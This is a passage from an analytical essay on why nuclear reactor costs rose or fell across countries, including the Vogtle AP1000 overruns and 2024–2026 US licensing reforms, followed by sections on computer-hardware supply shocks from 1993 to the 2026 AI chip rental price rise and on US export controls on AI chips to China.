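| France | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 7.1 | 0.36 |
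| United Kingdom | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 9.3 | 0.15 |

Across the sample, more uniformity went with faster construction. But Britain had the most uniform program and built almost as slowly as the United States, while Japan built a fairly mixed set of reactors faster than any other country. Standardization helps, but other factors evidently affect construction speed too.

### South Korea's falling costs

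South Korea is the only one of the seven countries studied by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus where reactor construction costs fell continuously. Their paper, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, describes two unusual features of the South Korean program. The country skipped the small demonstration reactors that other countries began with, and developed its own design only after importing large foreign ones. A single utility, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, also designs, builds, owns and runs the plants.

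That utility also supplied the cost figures. Koomey and colleagues point out that no independent auditor has checked them and complain that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had not released their data. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers cost data for download, which partly answers the complaint about release but not the one about auditing. Koomey and colleagues also argue that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up during long projects. This objection is serious for countries whose projects became slower, but weaker for South Korea, where construction took about five years on average.

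Construction times give some independent support to the Korean cost figures, because they come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of when work on each reactor began and when it connected to the grid. A utility could understate its spending more easily than it could hide a five-year delay. Short construction times make a large hidden overrun unlikely, but they don't prove that costs fell as much as the utility reported.

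### Why Chinese costs fell

Liu and colleagues attribute China's cost record mainly to domestic suppliers. Until 2005 China imported reactors while its own firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010 it extended local production to safety-critical components and built about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese-made parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher share of domestic content generally cost less per kilowatt.

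Domestic content, experience and the scale of the supply chain all grew over the same years, so this correlation cannot show that local production caused the whole fall in costs. A later essay, *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* (Liu 2025), says that the available data do not show how much of the fall came from labor costs, scale, financing or hidden subsidies. Liu adds that costs seem to level off in both China and South Korea once domestic content passes 75%, which suggests a one-time saving from replacing expensive imports.

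Liu found that repeating a reactor design saved money mostly over the first several units, after which costs fell little. China's recent move to more advanced designs has raised costs again.

China's rules are more predictable than America's, though its approvals aren't always quick. One advanced reactor, at Shidaowan, took 18 years from proposal to operation. But the government has never canceled or denied a project after the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it as part of the national plan, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?*. Of 30 reactors under construction, work on 19 began within a couple of weeks of final approval. Builders therefore had less reason to fear that they would have to change or stop work on a half-finished plant.

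Suppliers could also count on future orders. The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* reports that the Chinese government has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022 and currently plans to have about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030. That volume can justify special equipment and permanent staff at a factory. American suppliers could not count on such orders after 1974, when demand for new reactors collapsed.

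Two other advantages explain less of the trend. State banks lend to nuclear projects at rates as low as 1.4%, but this doesn't lower overnight costs. Chinese nuclear construction workers earn about $12,000 a year, against roughly $80,000 for American ones, which helps explain why Chinese reactors are cheap but not why they became cheaper.

### Strict rules and stable rules

The experience of France and China suggests that strict safety rules alone were not enough to produce the American pattern. France's later reactors had better safety features, but their costs rose far less than American costs did. China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, and its overall costs stayed roughly level.

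Safety requirements still cost money. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, used a cost model to compare a 1,400-megawatt Korean reactor with a 1,000-megawatt version designed for Europe. The European version was clearly more expensive per unit of power. Much of the difference came from a second containment shell and a "core catcher", which holds molten fuel after an accident. Such features raise the cost of every plant, but builders know about them before they start and don't have to tear out finished work to add them.

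Heikkilä also modeled the same French-German reactor, the EPR, at Taishan in China and Hinkley Point C in Britain. The British plant was much more expensive, largely because of material and labor prices. Stable supply chains also shortened Taishan's schedule. These are model estimates, but they suggest that much of the cost gap between two countries can come from factors other than their safety rules.

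French rules may have been stable partly because regulators lacked the independence to demand expensive changes. They worked inside the industry ministry or under the control of the state agency that developed reactors, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently of the government and the industry. The evidence therefore shows that a country can improve safety without American-style cost growth, but not whether France could have done so with a strict and independent regulator.

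### Whether higher costs spread abroad

Reactor costs rose in several countries at around the same time. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) examined seven countries and found that costs switched from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. Koomey and colleagues read the data of Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus as showing increases almost everywhere except South Korea. The American increase might have spread, but inflation in construction costs, larger reactors and shared safety concerns could all have contributed to a common rise.

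Accidents also affected construction in other countries. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's coefficients from six-country data imply that construction took about 54% longer in the United States after Three Mile Island and about 15% longer in the other five countries. When they studied only France and the United States, they found no significant effect of the accident on France. These estimates may include the effects of other changes after 1979, but the difference between the United States and the other countries is large.

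Koomey and colleagues argue that nuclear power has no single worldwide learning rate because local contractors build each plant on site, under national institutions. As a result, experience spreads poorly between countries, and so do many of the causes of high costs. By contrast, factories mass-produce solar panels and AI chips for a world market. American rules could make a reactor in New York prohibitively expensive without changing what Korean or Chinese builders had to do. China had built 58 operating reactors by 2024, while American construction had almost stopped.

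## Vogtle and the attempt to bring US nuclear costs back down

The long halt in American reactor construction ended in March 2013, when crews poured the first concrete for new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Both projects used the AP1000, a 1,100-megawatt Westinghouse design that builders assemble largely from prefabricated modules. A 2006 plan allowed 42 months from first concrete to commercial operation. Vogtle 3 took 124 months, and V.C. Summer's owners abandoned construction in 2017.

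*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares these projects with Chinese plants of the same design. The table gives costs for pairs of reactors, not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | First concrete | Early estimate | Later cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | 2009 | 32.4 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) | Opened in 2018 |
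| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | 2013 | $9.8 billion | Over $9 billion spent, up to $24 billion forecast | Abandoned in 2017 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 2013 | $14 billion | About $35 billion | Opened in 2023 and 2024 |

Vogtle's owners paid about $31 billion of the $35 billion total, and Westinghouse bore most of the rest. The overnight cost was about $11,000 per kilowatt, or roughly $25 billion for both reactors, so the total probably includes interest. Pielke converts the overnight cost to $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. That is less than the nearly $11,000 that utilities paid for the most expensive reactors finished after Three Mile Island, but several times what they paid in the 1960s.

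### What the halt had taken away

A company that makes reactor parts needs a quality program that meets nuclear standards, with trained inspectors and complete records. Without orders, it has little reason to keep paying for one. When the AP1000 projects began, companies had to open or convert factories to make the structural modules, and the builders bought other components from dozens of suppliers around the world. At the module factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, NRC inspectors found the quality program inadequate, and the repairs used up much of the time that prefabrication should have saved. Pielke cites a Department of Energy finding that some components at Vogtle failed 40–80% of their tests.

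Late modules also delayed other work. Cranes lower an AP1000's largest pieces through the open top of the building in a strict order, so one missing piece can hold up the next several.

Both American projects also ran short of qualified craft workers. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at the two sites installed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than the industry's cost guidelines assume. They suggest that gaps in training and the extra quality checks on modules were among the causes. In the years after Three Mile Island, crews had been two to three times slower than the guidelines for both materials.

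*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much milder figure. In 2020 and 2021, Vogtle's crews spent about 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work that the plan counted as one hour, so productivity was about 75% of what managers expected. The two results are compatible because this one is measured against a plan that Vogtle's managers had already revised after years of trouble, while the other is measured against industry guidelines for how fast work should go at a typical plant.

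Experienced managers were also scarce. When the construction company Bechtel audited V.C. Summer, it found unclear responsibilities, a schedule with too little detail, and drawings that crews often could not build from. Both projects started before engineers finished the detailed design, and they issued thousands of changes after the NRC granted the licenses.

The new design probably caused much of the delay in both countries. China had been building reactors steadily, yet Sanmen 1 took nine years and five months, only 11 months less than Vogtle 3. The halt may have contributed more to Vogtle's cost overrun than to its delay, since Sanmen finished 54% over its early estimate and Vogtle about 150% over. But Vogtle's estimate was also poor. State regulatory staff testified that Georgia Power, the lead owner, "grossly under-estimated" the cost for ten years, according to the Southern Alliance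 for Clean Energy's *Vogtle Units 3 & 4 (VCM 23)* (2020).

Builders did better when they could repeat a design. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3. In China's second series of AP1000-type plants, which uses mostly Chinese parts, crews have reached construction milestones in about half the time on average.

### What regulation did at Vogtle

In 1989 the NRC created a licensing process to prevent the late rule changes that had been so expensive in the 1970s. A utility could get permission to build and operate a plant in one step, before construction. In return, it had to follow the approved design and get the NRC's consent for changes. Because Vogtle's design was unfinished, its owners had to file more than 180 requests to amend the license. The approval process added time and paperwork, but most of the requests would have been unnecessary if the owners had waited for a complete design.

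Some delay came more directly from the regulator. In 2011 Georgia Power blamed a five-month delay on the NRC's design approval and licensing, according to *Electric customers beware* (2011), by the campaign group NC WARN. The state's construction monitor thought the project had more fundamental problems. The American AP1000 also had to meet a rule on aircraft impacts that the first Chinese plants did not follow. Westinghouse made the changes this required before construction, so they should have been much cheaper than a backfit.

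Safety paperwork is harder to classify, because federal rules required records proving that each piece of work met the specifications, but Vogtle's managers let thousands of incomplete reports pile up. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one state monitor estimated the backlog delayed the reactors by several months and added around $500 million to their cost. Even if regulation caused all of that increase, it is only 2–3% of the overrun.

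The contracts made poor management more damaging. V.C. Summer had a fixed-price contract, like the turnkey plants of the 1960s. But Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 voided the contract, and the owners abandoned the plant. At Vogtle, Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid the owners $3.7 billion to get out of the project. The owners brought in Bechtel and continued with additional federal guarantees.

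The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff Webinar* (2023) lists six root causes of overruns, none of which is a new safety rule: incomplete design, a poor schedule, weak quality control, poor risk assessment, a shortage of experienced labor, and COVID-19.

Forsyth and colleagues also try to divide the blame between the parties. They modeled the $1.31 billion difference in cost, including interest, between a well-run plant and a typical one in 1987. Rework accounts for 48% of the difference, low productivity for 30%, and interest and late supplies for the rest. They attribute 36% of the rework to the regulator, which is about 17% of the whole difference (0.36 × 0.48).

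That share does not apply to Vogtle, because the model assumes that the regulator causes all rework due to an unfinished design. This assumption is reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s, when the NRC often changed its requirements during construction. At Vogtle, the companies chose to start construction before the design was finished. No one has measured regulation's share of the overrun there, but the evidence suggests that it was smaller than the share due to the unfinished design and poor management.

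### New laws and rules, 2024–2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. It lowered the fees that advanced reactor developers pay for NRC reviews and required the agency to make efficiency part of its mission.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One set a goal of having ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. Another, Executive Order 14300, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up licensing and rewrite its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, the order also called for a faster route to approval for designs that the Energy or War Department had already tested.

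By mid-November 2026 the NRC had issued several final rules:

- In March it created a more flexible licensing process, called Part 53, for any type of reactor. The process is optional, and the older ones remain available, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). A second rule issued at the same time simplified environmental reviews, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes.
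- In October it finalized the route for designs that the two departments had tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements.
- Later that month it set up faster tracks for hearings in which opponents contest a license. Most cases should now take about a year and the simplest about six months, Newsroom America reports.
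- In November it told its independent committee of safety experts to concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Larger changes, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, were still proposals in September. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) describes the overhaul as possibly the most consequential in a generation. By that month, the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

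### Whether anything has become cheaper

There is no evidence yet that these changes have lowered the cost of building a plant. The new licensing rules took effect only in 2026, and a large reactor takes years to build. The American Action Forum notes that Vogtle 3 and 4 are still the only reactors to reach commercial operation under the 1989 process. The savings from Vogtle 3 to Vogtle 4 came from practice and predate the reforms.

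Licensing may become cheaper. NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But applications are a small part of a plant's cost. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC expects the rule to save a net $152 million to $203 million in total, less than 1% of Vogtle's cost.

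Spangler and colleagues expect much larger savings from repetition. In their moderate scenario, the second American AP1000 plant would cost $10,000 per kilowatt, the third $7,800 and the fourth $6,200. Costs fall 38% from the second plant to the fourth, which is one doubling of experience, whereas the French and American data imply a fall of about 8% per doubling. Costs could fall faster at first as the design is finished and crews are trained, but the projection is still optimistic. It also assumes that utilities build without long gaps between projects.

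Continuous building requires orders, and the Energy Department thinks five to ten reactors of one design would be enough to get suppliers to invest. In 2025, Spangler and colleagues still described investors' reluctance to finance the next plant as the immediate barrier. Finishing V.C. Summer was under discussion, and Westinghouse listed 20 AP1000s that customers in Poland, Bulgaria, Ukraine and India had contracted for or selected.

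### The demand from AI companies

After decades of flat electricity demand, American grid planners nearly doubled their five-year growth forecast in 2023, from 2.6% to 4.7%, according to the Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*. Data centers were a major reason, along with new factories and electric transport. Owners were closing reactors as recently as 2022, but by 2024 they were planning to restart some, according to the department's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024). Microsoft, for example, agreed in 2024 to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed five years earlier.

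Utility Dive reported that the department used this demand to argue for building several reactors of the same design. AI contributed to the change in policy by bringing wealthy customers who needed electricity quickly, but many supporters of nuclear power wanted to cut carbon emissions or compete with China.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes using this demand to justify looser rules. In the institute's report *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to pressure on regulators to abandon both the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle and the assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. They argue that no one has offered well-tested replacements.

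They also criticize plans by Microsoft, Westinghouse and others to draft licensing documents with language models. They argue that engineers learn how safe a plant is partly by working through the safety argument themselves, and that a small error in a document could be catastrophic. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the orders had the NRC consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although both have an interest in speeding up AI.

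Guerra and Khlaaf's most practical objection is that AI companies want large amounts of new power by 2028, while nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. Vogtle supports this point. Even on Spangler and colleagues' seven-year schedule, an AP1000 started in 2027 would open in 2034. Looser rules for new plants could therefore do little for the data centers now under construction, though they might help later ones. The safety warnings are predictions, and the new rules have not been in force long enough to test them.

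### Rules change faster than suppliers

The NRC proposed its rule on previously tested designs in April 2026 and finalized it in October. Rebuilding the ability to construct reactors took much longer. Vogtle took eleven years from first concrete to the opening of its second reactor. The project produced one finished design, a set of working suppliers and about 30,000 trained workers, according to an Energy Department count cited in Canary Media's *To meet US nuclear goals, big reactors need to get built today*. Those suppliers and workers will move on to other work if no one orders another plant soon.

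A policy that stops an industry from building can therefore keep the industry's costs high long after the policy ends, but only if it lasts long enough for the suppliers and skilled workers to disappear. American nuclear rules lasted that long because demand for new reactors collapsed in the 1970s and few customers pressed for change. When demand returned, a Democratic president signed the ADVANCE Act and a Republican one ordered the rewrite less than a year later. An accident could reverse policy again, and Guerra and Khlaaf warn that one could leave the public with a lasting distrust of nuclear power.

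## Supply shocks in computer hardware: 1993, 2011 and 2026

American reactors became more expensive over about two decades. The price of computer hardware has never risen for that long, but accidents and shortages have interrupted its fall several times. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, since revised) uses two of these interruptions as evidence that governments could deliberately slow the fall by regulating chip factories.

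### Branwen's proposal

Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has made computing cheaper for over 60 years. In 2012, some people expected human-level machine intelligence to come from scanning a brain and simulating it in detail, while others expected it to come from programs designed from scratch. Brain simulation seemed to need far more computing power, so Branwen wanted to slow Moore's law to make it more likely that the designed kind came first, rather than to slow AI in general. Today's frontier AI also needs enormous computing power, so the argument now applies to it too.

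Branwen asked whether governments could do this but did not argue in the essay that they should, and warned that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

The argument starts from how concentrated chip manufacturing was. Fewer than 14 companies did most of it worldwide. Twenty companies could make chips with 130-nanometer features, by then an old technology, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometers. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power interruption at one Toshiba plant cut world production of flash memory by an estimated 7.5%.

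Rising factory costs push the chip industry to concentrate further. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one 2017 estimate for a new one was $20 billion, a doubling about every five years. Such a factory can use 60 megawatts of power, so it would be hard to hide.

Regulation might instead scatter production among smaller factories. Branwen replies that chipmakers learn to cut costs as they make more chips, so small factories would have higher costs per chip. Pushing production into them would raise chip prices, which is what the regulator wants.

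However, an expensive factory can make chips more cheaply than a cheap one if it makes enough of them. According to a 2003 article that Branwen quotes, factories processed 20 silicon wafers an hour in the early 1990s and 40 to 50 a decade later. Branwen also cited simple economic models in which companies would stop building new factories between 2015 and 2025. But according to Epoch AI's figures, the price-performance of AI chips was still improving quickly at the end of 2025.

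Readers raised several objections when Branwen posted the essay online:

- A temporary disruption raises prices without raising the cost of manufacturing. Research continues in the meantime, so prices should return to their old trend once the factories recover.
- Investors will replace lost factories as long as they expect a good return. A lasting effect would require lowering that return for years.
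- Many customers could pay several times more for chips, so the industry could keep advancing on fewer sales. Branwen answered that a tenfold increase in processor prices would be catastrophic for data centers, which already spent heavily on energy.
- Slower computing would also delay medical research and other protections against disaster. Branwen accepted that these losses could be very large.

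The 2011 floods offer a test of the first objection, and the events of 2026 bear on the third.

### The resin fire of 1993

On July 4, 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Niihama, Japan, cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Estimates of the factory's share range from 60% to more than 90%. Speculators rushed to buy memory chips. Within four weeks the average spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte.

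Large computer makers such as IBM and Apple had long-term contracts, and the price they paid rose much less, from $37 in May to $55. An industry analyst expected the shortage to add about $30 to the cost of each of their machines, compared with $100 to $150 for small manufacturers that bought on the spot market.

Jim Handy, a memory analyst whom Branwen quotes, recalls that the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. Yet the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, longer than any before it. Handy says that a mild shortage was already developing, that the fire made it serious, and that other factors prolonged it.

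Branwen suspects that the fire had a longer effect, because memory prices stayed roughly flat from 1993 to about 1997. Handy's account fits the timing better. The factory was running again in a little over four months, so lost resin cannot explain high prices two years later. Strong demand is a more likely cause, since the fire happened during a boom in personal computers, but Branwen's sources do not measure how much demand contributed. A government that restricted a similarly replaceable input might cause a panic, but it could not count on keeping prices high afterward.

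### The Thai floods of 2011

The floods that hit Thailand in October 2011 did more lasting damage. They struck an area that accounted for a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but the industry's shipments did not recover until September 2012.

Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in large numbers, paid about 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011. Its cost rose as high as 6 cents and did not return to 4 cents until September 2013. Industry forecasters had expected the market to recover within three months to a year.

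Backblaze's cost had fallen by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 2.2 cents by September 2013, but the company was paying nearly twice that.

Branwen concluded that the floods had also slowed later progress. That conclusion depends on the assumption that storage prices normally halve every year, a rule of thumb known as Kryder's law. Backblaze saw much slower declines. In August 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. The table compares Branwen's forecasts from that point with what a 26% yearly fall would have produced.

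| Gigabytes per dollar | Branwen's forecast | At 26% a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 32 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 36 | 33 |

Most of the apparent slowdown disappears when prices are compared with the slower trend. The comparison is rough, because Backblaze bought in bulk and Branwen tracked the cheapest drives on a retail website. But it suggests that once the factories recovered, prices fell from their higher level nearly as fast as before. They did not fall faster than usual, so the reader who expected a return to the old trend by 2013 was wrong.

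The clearer slowdown came later, between January 2015 and January 2017, when Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 26%, or about 14% a year. Flood damage is a poor explanation, because shipments had recovered more than two years earlier.

Technical limits are one alternative explanation. In 2011, 3-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte drives within a few months. By 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives. Manufacturers may have found it harder to fit more data on a drive cheaply. Backblaze also wondered whether customers had stopped wanting larger drives, which would have left manufacturers with too few sales to bring down the cost.

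Industry consolidation is another possible cause. Mergers had reduced scores of drive makers to three, which probably weakened the pressure to cut prices. The floods did not cause the last round of mergers, because the two largest makers, Western Digital and Seagate, agreed to their major acquisitions in the spring of 2011, months before the floods. Consolidation alone would tend to keep all drives expensive, but larger drives in particular failed to become better value than smaller ones. That suggests technical limits or weak demand more than consolidation, though three dominant sellers could also have chosen to charge more for their newest products. Separating these causes would require the manufacturers' cost data.

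The floods therefore probably caused a one-time increase in storage costs that delayed their decline by about two years, and something else slowed the decline afterward.

### Rental prices in 2026

AI chip rents rose in 2026 after a long decline. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data, a company that tracks the market (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*). Some of the 2026 increase only reversed this fall.

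Several sources measure the rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveys cloud companies and their customers about contract prices, and finds that capacity available without a contract had sold out by March 2026. Scott's (2026) *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* gives the list prices of Nebius, which rents out Nvidia chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers.

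| Measure | Period | Price per chip-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | Oct 2025 to Mar 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +38% |
| H100, Nebius list price (Scott) | May to Oct 2026 | $2.95 to $4.50 | +53% |
| B300, Nebius list price (Scott) | May to Oct 2026 | $6.10 to $9.50 | +56% |
| Chips from 2024 or later, advertised median (Sarı) | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 | +157% |
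| Chips from 2020–23, advertised median (Sarı) | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 | +19% |
| Oldest chips, advertised median (Sarı) | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 | −40% |

The 157% figure overstates the rise for any particular chip, because the mix of chips on offer changed. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 chips were not yet widely available in October 2024. List prices can also differ from what buyers pay. Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 in October, when EconoTimes reported transactions averaging $2.74.

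Short-term prices for the newest chips moved most. Ornn's index of live rental prices recorded about $2.31 an hour for the B200 in early March. The price reached a record $6.11 on May 30, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). But Silicon Data's chief executive said around the middle of the year that B200 rents had risen only about 20% since January, according to 潘's *AI算力成本節節攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, which relays reporting by the technology news site The Information. Prices had already dropped from their peak by then, which explains some of the disagreement. The two companies may also be measuring different kinds of rental.

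In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rental price would return to its peak. By November 28 its "implied" rental price was $9.52, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This measure may not be comparable with Ornn's.

Other prices were falling by then. Some long leases became 30–40% cheaper within a few weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). SpaceX, a large owner of AI chips, cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers said some AI startups were trying to rent out servers they had reserved but did not need (The Information, *Some AI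 Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh thinks new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips may also free some capacity for American developers.

### How much of the rent was a scarcity premium

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects contract prices that give a rough idea of how far rents exceeded owners' costs. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, while those with five-year contracts paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building the capacity cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year, spread over five years.

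Running costs add only about $0.9 million a year per megawatt in Epoch AI's model of a data center. The short-term price was therefore more than three times the cost of supply, while some five-year customers paid little more than cost. Scarcity explains only part of this difference. Owners have reason to accept a lower price on a long contract because it protects them if prices fall, and some of the five-year contracts may have been signed before prices rose.

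Scarcity can also make long contracts more expensive. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

### Memory, power and demand

Memory prices rose sixfold in a year, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers passed some of this increase on to customers. 潘 reports that the cost of some server components moved by as much as 40% in a week, and that one cloud executive said a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips cost 10–15% more than normal.

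These increases explain only a small part of the rise in rents. Servers account for 59% of the yearly cost of compute in Epoch AI's model, so making them 15% more expensive would raise the total by about 9%, whereas Nebius raised its B300 price by 56%.

Today's memory prices don't raise the cost of running an H100 bought in 2023. They affect its rent indirectly, because expensive new servers make customers more willing to keep renting old ones. The rise in H100 rents was therefore almost entirely a scarcity premium.

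Electricity was also too small a cost to raise rents by this much, but access to power did limit how quickly owners could add capacity. According to a post on CFA UK's forum for investment professionals, grid connections, permits and construction can take years however much money a company has. None of the price data shows whether chips or powered buildings limited capacity more.

Demand kept growing despite these limits because chips became more useful. SemiAnalysis says that Blackwell chips can now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on advanced AI work as the previous generation did a year ago. The firm's spending on Anthropic's Claude models reached an annual rate of $10.95 million, which it considers worthwhile for the advantage over competitors. Jumps in the B200's price also tended to coincide with major model releases.

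Older chips benefited too. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older chips valuable. The cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model, so customers had good reason to rent any hardware that could run it.

More productive chips also help explain how the price of AI could fall while chip rents rose. If a chip's rent doubles but its output rises thirtyfold, the hardware cost of each token falls by 93%. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the year's steep fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

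### Development and spending while prices rose

The shortage did force AI companies to make choices. The cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was making "tough trades" between projects because it lacked compute. Anthropic restricted access to its newest model, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

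Small customers were the most exposed, as in 1993. 潘 reports that some cloud companies may have been steering capacity toward large buyers, leaving less for those who rented by the hour. The biggest developers had agreed to long contracts years earlier and had little exposure to spot prices, according to Smalera's *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* (2026). Spot prices are therefore a poor measure of what it cost to train a frontier model.

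There is no clear sign that the higher rents slowed frontier development overall. Anthropic was still spending heavily on compute in the third quarter, and cloud companies were expanding quickly. Scott reports that Nebius told investors it could already sell all of its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. Development might still have gone faster with cheaper compute.

Customers' use of AI surged in 2026, but growth in their spending on it slowed sharply, Phillips reports. The lead economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most, because cheap models could do much of their work. Falling token prices caused this slowdown, so it is not evidence that expensive chips discouraged customers. The slowdown could still hurt AI developers, who were paying more for scarce chips while charging less for each token.

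### Why 2026 does not show what regulation would do

Suppose that an hour on a chip costs $2 and customers use 100 million hours. A better model comes out, and customers now want 200 million hours at that price, but owners can supply only 150 million. The price rises to $4, at which point customers want only the 150 million hours available. Usage has still grown by half. Now suppose that there is no new model, and a regulation raises the price to the same $4. Customers have no new reason to pay more, so they use fewer than 100 million hours.

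Shortages and regulation also differ in where the extra money goes. In 2026 it went to chip owners, memory makers and Nvidia, who could use it to expand. High rents also helped attract investors, and Nebius sold $5.75 billion of convertible notes in August. New supply then pushes prices back down, which may have begun with the discounts of late November. A tax would send the money to the government, and a slow approval process would use it up in staff time and delay, so neither would reward companies for adding capacity. A legal limit on chip production would again create a scarcity premium, but competitors could not remove that premium by building more while the limit lasted.

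The Thai floods are a closer comparison, because they raised prices by reducing supply while demand stayed much the same. But drive makers knew the water would recede, and they rebuilt their factories. Companies facing a permanent rule would have more reason to redesign their products, move production or change how they use computing power.

The 2026 price rise gives some support to Branwen's reader who thought customers could pay far more for chips. AI companies kept expanding through increases that might have ruined a seller of cheap personal computers. They could afford to because each hour of computing had become more valuable to them. To make them use less compute than before, a regulator would have to add costs faster than that value grew.

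## US export controls: making AI chips dearer for China

The 2026 shortage raised prices for almost everyone who needed AI compute, while US export controls single out buyers in China. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses to send China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Higher costs are more a side effect of the policy than its goal. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls are mainly about AI rather than semiconductors, because advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips. But a developer who can't buy the best chip must use worse ones or find a way around the rules, and either can make computation more expensive.

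### How the rules work and how they have changed

BIS classifies chips largely by their total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. BIS normally refuses licenses for chips above its limits, a policy called "presumption of denial". The controls also cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

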